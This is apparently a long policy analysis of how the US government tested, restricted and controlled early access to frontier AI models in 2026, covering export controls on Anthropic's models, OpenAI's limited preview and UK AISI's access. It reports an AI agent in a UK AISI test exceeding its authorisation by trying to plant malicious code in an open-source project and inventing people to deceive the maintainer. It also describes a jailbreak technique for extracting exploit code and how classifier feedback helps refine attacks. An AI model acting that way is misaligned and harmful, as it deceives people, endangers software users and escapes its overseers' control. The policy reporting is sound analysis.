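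Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. An early version can be much weaker than the finished one, as UK AISI's two tests of Mythos suggest. But a company that submits a nearly finished model has less time to fix whatever the testers find.

During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan took "employees" to mean the company's own staff. If so, the government would be restricting the internal use of unreleased models, a restriction the order does not mention. The word could also mean government employees, which would fit Trump's promise to protect developers against insider risk.

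### One model's route through the process

An American company might plan to give a new closed model to 50 banks and software companies on 1 March. It would ask the government in January whether the model is covered, hand over a copy on 30 January and hope for an answer before 1 March.

| Stage | What Trump's order provides | What the public cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| January: the company asks whether the model is covered | Developers can ask about models under development | The threshold, and what evidence the company must supply |
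| 30 January: the government gets a copy | Up to 30 days' access, with protections for the developer | Whether the safeguards are on, who may use the copy and for what |
| February: the NSA runs the benchmark | A classified test of cyber capability | The tasks, the number of attempts and the scoring |
| Late February: the director decides | He consults other officials | How he weighs the score, and whether the company can see it |
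| Late February: the two sides settle the list of partners | They choose the partners together | Who is eligible, and who decides if they disagree |
| 1 March: the partners get the model | The date is the developer's own plan | What officials do if they have not finished |

The company may not know much more than the public. As the newsletter essay *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* points out, a developer has to approach the government to learn whether its model is covered. The order offers no appeal if the developer disagrees with the answer.

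The Brennan Center called it "anybody's guess" what would happen if the 30 days ran out before the testers finished. On its text alone, the order would let the company release the model, because it counts the 30 days back from the company's own release date and gives nobody the power to extend them. The company would still have to guess how officials would react. De Mooy wants the framework to say that release is the default unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why.

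The choice of partners could matter as much commercially as the test. De Mooy said that roughly 100 organisations had approved early access in August, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them. Early access lets a bank repair its systems before attackers get a similar model, and may also give it a head start over competitors. It was also unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

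### What developers disclose

No score from the NSA's benchmark is publicly known. A company that learned its model's classified score could not publish it in a system card. It might be able to report that the test took place, unless the framework's nondisclosure terms forbid that too.

The companies' descriptions of outside testing are too general to show whether the NSA took part. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* mentions "internal and external jailbreak testing", meaning attempts to get around the model's safeguards, but the external testers could be contractors, researchers or government agencies. Jailbreak testing also measures how well the safeguards hold, while the NSA's benchmark measures how well the model can hack.

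OpenAI was more explicit about its dealings with the government when it launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the company as saying it had previewed "our plans and the models' capabilities" to the government before the launch. The launch came five weeks before the benchmark was due, so the preview is not evidence of a test under the finished process.

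Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in early June, also came too soon to report such a test, but it shows a difficulty the NSA will face. The two products are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use and blocks high-risk work in areas such as cybersecurity, while Mythos has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a few trusted partners. A benchmark could therefore put Mythos above the threshold and Fable below it. The NSA could label only Mythos and rely on Fable's safeguards to hold, but if it labels the underlying model, a product on general sale becomes a covered frontier model too.

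## Export controls on Anthropic's models and government control of early access, June and July 2026

The Commerce Department restricted both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before the NSA had finished a benchmark to test them with. Anthropic had released the two models on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to them. The restriction applied in every country and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

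The requirement took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

### What the government objected to

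Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

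The evidence came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking Fable to read a codebase and fix any problems.

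The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that officials used export controls only after Anthropic refused their request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the ban a misunderstanding and said the flaws were minor and already known.

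Anthropic later tested its claim that Fable had added nothing new. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that eight models, including Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. If these results are correct, a foreign intelligence service would have gained nothing from the answers in Amazon's report.

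But those answers don't fully show how dangerous the technique was. If a request to fix code gets Fable to find easy flaws, it might also get Fable to find hard ones, which few other models can find. Anthropic said the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but outsiders can't check that claim because neither Amazon's report nor the government's analysis is public.

The ban also shows that voluntary testing gives a company little protection. Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government, UK AISI and private testers, who spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Officials still restricted the model three days after the launch because of a much narrower finding from another company.

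### What ended the ban

*Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials during the two weeks of talks that followed. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed restricted.

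Mythos was brought back first, even though it had fewer safeguards. The government could approve each organisation that used it, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable, so preventing misuse of Fable depended on its safeguards.

Anthropic therefore trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. It says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. An attacker could still succeed by trying repeatedly. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says that the few replies that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and that it also monitors for repeated misuse. The new classifier also blocks more of ordinary programmers' harmless requests.

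CAISI tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose weakness had led to the ban. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published its own account.

Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with company staff on hand during the tests. It would report serious jailbreaks quickly, share its threat reports before publishing them and set aside computing power for government testing. Some of this continued existing work. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes the security commitments as given in exchange for the end of the licence requirement. The government thus gained more help for its testers than Trump's order of 2 June had asked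 companies to give.

There was no agreed standard for how severe a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on added capability, but it would perhaps score high on ease of use. The companies would still have to decide how to weigh the four scores, and officials could ignore the result.

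### How Commerce used export law

The Commerce Department controls exports of goods, software and certain technical information under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. Companies can normally check a published list to see whether they need a licence. No export controls had previously applied to access to Anthropic's models.

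Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. Such a letter binds the company immediately, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a new rule. Commerce has often used these letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

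The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

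Both provisions still require an export. Sending a copy of a model to another country would clearly qualify. BIS also applies the rules to foreigners who are already in the United States. If one of them receives controlled technology or source code there, BIS counts it as an export to the country they come from, known as a "deemed export". If a Canadian engineer in Seattle studies a controlled design, the law treats her employer as having sent it to Canada. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

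So the legality of the ban depends largely on whether Claude "releases" technology when it answers a foreigner's prompt. The user sees the answer but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. Lawyers have suggested three things that Commerce might be treating as the technology:

| The controlled technology | Whom the control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who work with them | Customers never receive the weights |
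| Dangerous answers, such as working attack code | Foreign users who receive such answers | Most answers are harmless, and Lutnick named no controlled items that they help to build or use |
| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | BIS has traditionally treated remote use of software as a service, not an export |

The control on weights has the strongest legal basis, but it would do little to reduce the risk of foreign hackers using Fable. Rozenshtein points out that the control could also exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

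### The arguments for and against

The government's best argument is that a model's answers can contain controlled technology. Export law defines technology to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled. If Fable sends a foreign spy working attack code, it has clearly released that code. Commerce could argue that the safeguards had failed and Anthropic couldn't identify foreign users, so only a ban on all foreign access would prevent such releases. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear about foreign military intelligence some factual basis.

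Commerce could also point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign AI companies, including DeepSeek, of copying its models' abilities this way. If a company can reproduce much of a model from enough of its answers, selling access starts to resemble handing over the technology.

However, BIS told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent his letter. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. The House's vote suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

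Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares AI models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into object code it can run. Specialists can sometimes reverse engineer the source code from the object code, with much effort, but BIS still excludes object code from its rule on deemed exports. It is hard to see why each conversation with a model should count as a release because the model could be distilled, when sharing object code does not count as one even though it could be reverse engineered. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release.

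The ban also covered more countries than Section 744.22, which concerns military intelligence in listed countries. Lutnick barred Danish civilians as well as Russian officers. Commerce could reply that this keeps Russian officers from posing as Danes, but they could still pose as Americans, whom the letter allowed to keep using the models.

Anthropic could also argue that Fable falls under the regulations' exemption for widely disseminated software, since the company described it as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. This defence is less convincing because those people received only access to the model, not a copy of it. It would also be awkward to combine with the argument that giving someone access releases nothing.

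The government seems to have a stronger case than its opponents for applying the ban to employees who handle the weights, but a weaker one for applying it to ordinary customers. If Commerce won a ruling on customers, any American company that sells AI or security software over the internet could also need licences for its foreign users.

### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It had built its legal software around Fable. It asked the court to cancel the directive and, according to The Next Web (2026), also planned to seek an injunction against enforcement. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the directive exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. It also argued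 on free-speech grounds that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which US sanctions law protects from certain controls.

Commerce lifted the ban a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted and left the court less reason to decide the case. No ruling is publicly known. Commerce could therefore send a similar letter to another company, which would have to comply before contesting its legality.

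### OpenAI's limited preview

While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. ONCD and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit the release to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

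OpenAI agreed and began the preview on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but didn't build a complete attack by itself. OpenAI judged that Sol did not reach the company's "critical" threshold for cyber risk.

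OpenAI wrote that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. It had agreed to this one because it thought a limited preview was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light", but a White House official rejected the phrase: "No such permission is required or granted." By the official's account, the tests and meetings were voluntary and OpenAI chose its own release date.

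CAISI is the only US agency publicly known to have tested the models in either case. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* relays a report that the administration thought a staggered release would give US intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile users got the model. The agencies may have run secret tests during those 13 days, but nobody has confirmed it.

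### Who got the models early

Before the ban, Anthropic had chosen its own partners for Mythos, through the Glasswing programme. By late June the government had a say over both companies' lists:

| Model | Organisations with access | How they were chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos models, early June | About 200, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft | Anthropic invited them |
| Mythos 5, from 26 June | Reportedly more than 100 companies and agencies | The government approved a set of US organisations |
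| GPT-5.6, from 26 June | Reportedly about 20 at first | OpenAI supplied names and the government gave feedback |

The two figures for late June are weakly sourced. The Mythos 5 figure comes from an NPR report relayed by Enterprise DNA's *US Government Partially Lifts Anthropic Export Ban*, and the GPT-5.6 figure comes from *OpenAI wins Trump administration approval to broadly launch its GPT-5.6 models* (2026), published by the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. Anthropic described the approved users of Mythos 5 only as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Foreign members of Glasswing were still waiting at the end of June. The original ban, as worded, had also covered UK AISI's testers.

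It is also unclear how much choice OpenAI had over its list. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that customers needed government clearance, but that OpenAI described the process as sharing names and getting feedback. TechSpot, citing The Information, described it as case-by-case approval. These descriptions would be compatible if officials accepted every name, but not if they rejected a customer that OpenAI wanted to include. Neither side has disclosed such a rejection.

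On 17 July CNBC reported that the White House was dictating which organisations could use the newest models. The article, which ChinaTechNews reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cites two people familiar with the matter. One of them said future early releases would need explicit government approval for each partner. That would leave Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, with little independence.

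CNBC connected the change to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the administration had launched that week to help companies find and fix software flaws. One anonymous source said Gold Eagle would give the White House control over who could use new models. That would depart considerably from Trump's June order, which asked for a clearinghouse only to deal with vulnerabilities and gave developers a say in choosing trusted partners. A White House official again denied that the government approves releases and said their timing and scope were up to the companies. This denial doesn't fully rebut CNBC's report, since a company could choose its public release date but still need approval for its early partners.

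In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the list of trusted partners was still unknown to the public and much of the industry.

### Whether voluntary testing had become licensing

A licensing system requires a company to get permission before it acts, lets an official refuse, and penalises the company if it acts without permission. Anthropic was under such a system for 18 days, because it needed a licence to serve foreign users. The letter did not forbid it to serve Americans, but it had no practical way to serve only them.

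OpenAI received no known legal order, so whether it was compelled depends on what officials told it and what it expected to happen if it refused. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the two cases confirm that Trump's order had in practice created involuntary preapproval. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of politics, reached much the same view in August. It argued that the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, and that "no single step creates a licensing regime" but the steps together do.

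Lutnick's own words support the critics. After lifting the ban, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He had also spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, two days before the company's preview. An Axios source said Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" GPT-5.6. In Techopedia's blunter account, he warned Altman not to release the model publicly without prior approval. Both accounts are second-hand, but they are hard to reconcile with the White House's position that no approval exists.

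The administration relies on the order's statement that it does not create mandatory licensing, but that statement does not change export law. The statement also does not establish whether a company that received a call from the Commerce Secretary felt free to say no.

A more persuasive reason to doubt that the companies acted only under threat is that government involvement may have suited them. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, written before the ban, argues that leading developers may want a partnership with the White House because it lends them the authority of the state and helps keep out competitors. An OpenAI executive had told Politico that the company planned to push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems. Anthropic, even while protesting the ban, said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. OpenAI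 had also been working with officials on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so the ban can't explain all of its cooperation.

The export controls on Anthropic's models probably explain some of OpenAI's decision to accept a restricted preview. OpenAI had planned an open launch and publicly objected to the restriction, but accepted it two weeks after the government forced the best models of Anthropic, its main competitor, off the market. OpenAI also called the preview its best route to wider release, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought it could decline without consequence.

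The evidence is mixed on whether the government was punishing Anthropic in particular. Rozenshtein noted reports that it had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable abilities, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the ban. The courts split over the Pentagon's earlier action against the company. Judge Lin called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), while a divided appeals court backed the Pentagon (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Neither ruling concerned the Commerce Department. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 suggest that officials were worried about what the models could do as well as about Anthropic, although they treated OpenAI more gently.

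The clearest evidence of pressure would be a company that suffered for declining a request. Sacks's account of the Anthropic dispute fits that description, but Anthropic has never confirmed that it refused to fix the problem. If a company released a powerful model over officials' objections and faced no retaliation, that would be the clearest evidence of cooperation. Records of what Lutnick told Altman would also help, as would OpenAI's proposed list of preview customers, showing any names the government removed.

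## What foreign governments can and cannot test, and the dispute over Britain in 2026

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, until US agencies had tested them. It reversed course in October after a British minister lobbied against the request. UK AISI had been testing American models before their release since 2024, and few governments had closer ties to the American testers. If Washington could interrupt Britain's access with a request to two companies, it could interrupt other governments' access at least as easily.

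### Britain's access before the dispute

UK AISI has no legal right to see an unreleased model, so developers give it access voluntarily and can stop at any time. In late 2024 it tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 alongside its American counterpart, now called CAISI. Neither institute needed classified material for that work.

Its access later became much deeper. In September 2025, Anthropic said that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public versions and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). They also worked with early safeguards and data from the company's classifiers.

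This sort of access lets testers find weaknesses faster. When Claude refuses a customer's request, the customer learns only that the attempt failed. A tester who can also see how strongly a classifier reacted can tell whether a change of wording helped and keep improving the attack. Testing before release also lets the company change the safeguards before anyone relies on them.

### Mythos abroad, April to July 2026

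The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April made early access a concern for finance ministries as well as AI specialists. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, writes that finance ministers and central bankers held crisis meetings, fearing that someone could use the model to attack the financial system. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, called it "serious enough to warrant the attention of all the finance ministers".

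A foreign government might want access to Mythos to measure how dangerous it is, or to find vulnerabilities in its own networks before an attacker does. Britain got the first kind of access, and UK AISI tested Mythos Preview and published its results.

Other countries' access came mainly through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists an expansion of the project to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries, before the release of Mythos 5 in June. A bank in the programme could use Mythos to repair its own systems, but its government would learn what the model could do only if the bank told it. Even then, the bank's findings would come from looking for bugs in its own code rather than from a controlled test of the model.

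The American government could also use the model. The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI* reported that the NSA was already using Mythos while Anthropic withheld it from the public. Officials were then still debating what became President Trump's June order on testing.

The wording of the Commerce Department's 12 June export-control letter excluded UK AISI's testers along with other foreigners. CAISI examined the repaired safeguards before the ban ended, so Anthropic evidently kept the models running for some testers. It is not publicly known whether UK AISI also got an exemption.

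Any interruption was short. UK AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July, and the system card for Anthropic's next general model, Claude Opus 5, reports that the institute tested that model on simulated networks. Ticong points out that Anthropic let UK AISI test Mythos 5 even though, after the US government's review, the company offered the model only to selected American organisations.

In the July tests, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. UK AISI had switched on internet access and turned off the safeguards that normally limit Claude's hacking. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic accepted that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour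 had both contributed. It paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened the containment and monitoring of such tests.

### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 for general sale and Mythos 5.1 for vetted organisations only. It had not submitted Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI before the release, and Jones reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relays a Financial Times report that similar American organisations did get access.

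British testers could still learn something, because the two versions have identical weights. From 1 September they could use Fable 5.1 like any other customer and try to get around its safeguards, but they would learn much less about the model's underlying hacking ability than about Anthropic's filters.

Anthropic did not explain its decision. Its announcement described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of US organisations" and mentioned work with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad, which suggests that the government had a say in the decision. The July incident is another possible explanation, since Anthropic had paused some outside cyber tests and may not have been ready to resume them with UK AISI. But that would not explain why the company based the restriction on country. Mythos 5 had also been limited to US organisations, yet UK AISI had been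 able to test it.

The Financial Times' sources said the decision caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute. In public, the Cabinet Office said only that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

Jones reported, however, that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that week, on 3 September. OpenAI rated Astra's cyber capability as "critical", a level it had said in June that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach. If officials had routinely been keeping the most dangerous models from foreign testers, Astra should have been among them. Perhaps the US agencies had finished testing Astra in time, or nobody had yet asked OpenAI to wait.

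### The White House's request

On 24 September Politico reported that ONCD, the White House cyber office, had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model.

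A senior American official gave Politico two reasons for the hold, which lead to different policies. One was to make sure that US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. That reason supports holding back only models that are good at hacking, and only until American defenders have made their repairs. The other was "because they're American companies", which would justify testing every model at home first, for as long as the government liked.

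The official also said that this had been US policy for every new frontier model. UK AISI's earlier tests do not disprove that. Even if the institute tested Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 before their release, American agencies could have started sooner. But the US and UK institutes ran joint tests in 2024, so the policy probably began under the Trump administration. As far as the public record shows, it had not previously stopped Britain from testing a model before release.

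Two days before the Politico story, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the request as covering these models and counted Opus 5.5 as the second model Anthropic had withheld from UK AISI within a month. By then, British testers could buy access to the released versions, but they had lost the chance to find flaws before launch and would still have needed the developer's help to test versions without safeguards.

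News reports differ on how strong the pressure was. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing models, whereas Stan and Reuters described a request. No legal order is publicly known, and ONCD, a policy office, cannot forbid companies to share models. But the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic three months earlier, so a company that gave a British agency an unreleased model against the White House's wishes would have had good reason to expect similar action.

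The request also resembled the voluntary process in Trump's June order. If officials regard UK AISI as one of the order's "other trusted partners", the order already puts the US government ahead of it. But ONCD's request, as reported, covered new models in general, not only those with advanced cyber capabilities, and applied until the Americans had finished, without the order's 30-day limit.

### The reversal in October

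On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. According to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, developers could again give UK AISI early access "without running afoul of" the administration. Butcher relayed that the restored access covered models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had privately lobbied for it.

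Narayan confirmed the change in London the next day. He said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, and he credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. But he would not promise that the arrangement would last. He told Bloomberg that "when you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed" about its permanence (quoted in Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

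He had reason to be cautious. If Mythos 5.1 was an early result of the same policy, the White House had changed its position twice in about six weeks. The two governments also disagreed about regulation. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had told the United Nations that he would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common safety standards, while Trump preferred to let American developers largely police themselves. Nothing prevents an American official from linking early access to that dispute or to an unrelated one about trade.

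The terms of the reversal are also unclear. American agencies may have agreed to test at the same time as UK AISI, or they may still go first but finish sooner; the news reports fit both possibilities. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown whether the government's unpublished testing framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, the October decision might be an exception for Britain that officials could withdraw without changing the framework.

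There is good evidence that access resumed. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which reviews the model's system card, has a section on UK AISI's testing. The table of contents of the September card for Mythos 5.1 lists no such section. The November card places the British tests among its assessments of alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend, rather than in the chapter on cyber skills. UK AISI may also have run cyber tests, but its presence in the card doesn't establish that Britain recovered all the access it had before September.

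Britain had missed a generation of models and come back to a considerably stronger one. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a test of hacking in realistic scenarios. On a test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities, the score rose from 78.3% to 89.6%.

### Who can test what

The request concerned only early access to models. Washington has other advantages that it kept throughout, and they have different causes.

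| | United States | Britain | Other governments | Main cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Before release, under agreements with five companies, often with safeguards reduced | Before release, by voluntary agreement; interrupted in September 2026 | Usually as customers after release, or indirectly through vetted organisations | The companies' choice, under pressure from Washington |
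| Secret test material | The NNSA's nuclear knowledge and the NSA's cyber benchmark | Its own; American material only if Washington shares it | Their own, if they have any | Secrecy law for nuclear weapons, choice for cyber |
| Cleared staff and secure machines | Both, including a Top Secret cloud that has run Claude | Cleared staff; a company would have to install a model on a closed British system | Varies; the same need for a company's help | The companies' choice and US export powers |
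| Results | Its own, both secret and open | Its own, many of which it publishes | Mostly what others publish | Washington's choice |
| Power to delay others | Export controls and informal requests | None over access in the United States | None over access in the United States; the EU can restrict sales in Europe | Jurisdiction over the company |

Secrecy law is the main obstacle in this table only for nuclear test material, which falls under the limits on sharing Restricted Data. The NSA could choose to show its cyber benchmark to its British counterpart, GCHQ, which includes the National Cyber Security Centre, or to share a model's score without the tasks. Whether it does either is not public.

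Jurisdiction explains the last row. Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies with most of their staff and computers in the United States, so American officials can stop them from serving foreigners, but British officials can't stop them from serving Americans. If early partners now need government approval, as CNBC reported in July, a foreign bank that wanted an early model might need an American official's consent as well as the company's.

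Google DeepMind is a partial exception because its headquarters are in London. Its parent company is American, and the US government tests its models under an agreement with Google. Parliament could in principle require a laboratory in London to show its models to UK AISI, but it has not done so. According to Butcher, the measures that Narayan announced in October would impose stricter requirements on operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related breaches. Such requirements would not give British testers a right to see models.

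The European Union already has more legal power over American developers than Britain does. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and demand access to them, for instance to investigate a serious risk. Article 93 lets it require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The system card for Mythos 5.1 names an Irish subsidiary as the provider of Anthropic's general-purpose models in the European Economic Area, so the Commission can direct its demands to a company within EU jurisdiction.

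These powers depend on a company selling its model in Europe. The Commission could ask to examine Fable 5.1, which is on general sale, but it would have weaker grounds to examine a Mythos version that only American organisations can use, even though the weights are the same. A company could also delay its European launch to avoid an inspection. The Commission can more easily penalise a company after release than get a copy of its model beforehand. UK AISI does get copies before release, but it has no power to penalise companies.

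The remaining gaps come mostly from decisions that companies and the US government could reverse at any time. Anthropic and OpenAI could offer other governments the access they give Britain. The US government could let CAISI publish again. A company could install a model on a closed British network, although it might first want assurance that the Commerce Department would not object.

### Nuclear questions and the 1958 agreement

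Britain has one possible way around the limits on Restricted Data. In 1958 it signed the *Agreement for Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* with the United States, under a part of the US Atomic Energy Act that allows the exchange of nuclear weapons information with allies. The two governments have shared such information under the agreement ever since. France, also a nuclear power and an American ally, has no agreement of the same breadth.

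Article II allows the governments to exchange classified information that they jointly consider necessary for certain purposes, including making defence plans, training people to defend against nuclear weapons and evaluating potential enemies' ability to use them. Either side can also give the other information about weapons that the other needs to improve its own designs. In every case, the country sending the information must first decide that sharing it is not an unreasonable risk to its own security.

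Questions for testing Claude don't fit neatly under any of these headings. The best argument for including them is that an enemy might use a model to build or improve a bomb, so knowing what the model can do helps evaluate that enemy. A cautious lawyer might answer that the article refers to an enemy's use of nuclear weapons, not how it learned to make them. The provision on design fits worse, because the tests are meant to prevent the spread of weapons and would not improve a British warhead. Still, the two governments decide together what is necessary, so they could probably find a workable reading if both wanted one. There is no public sign that they have used the agreement to share AI test material.

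If the United States shared its questions, they would most likely go to the warhead designers at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, not to most of UK AISI's staff. The designers would still need a copy of the model on a closed British system, which a treaty between governments does not oblige Anthropic to provide. If they had a copy, they could write many of the questions themselves, but they would need to be careful with any that drew on American information, because the agreement limits who else may see it.

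A simpler arrangement would be for the NNSA to run the tests in its own cloud and tell a few British officials whether the model gave dangerous help. That result is much less sensitive than the test questions and the model's answers, though it could still be classified. Britain would have to trust the American judgement, but it would at least know whether there was a problem.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

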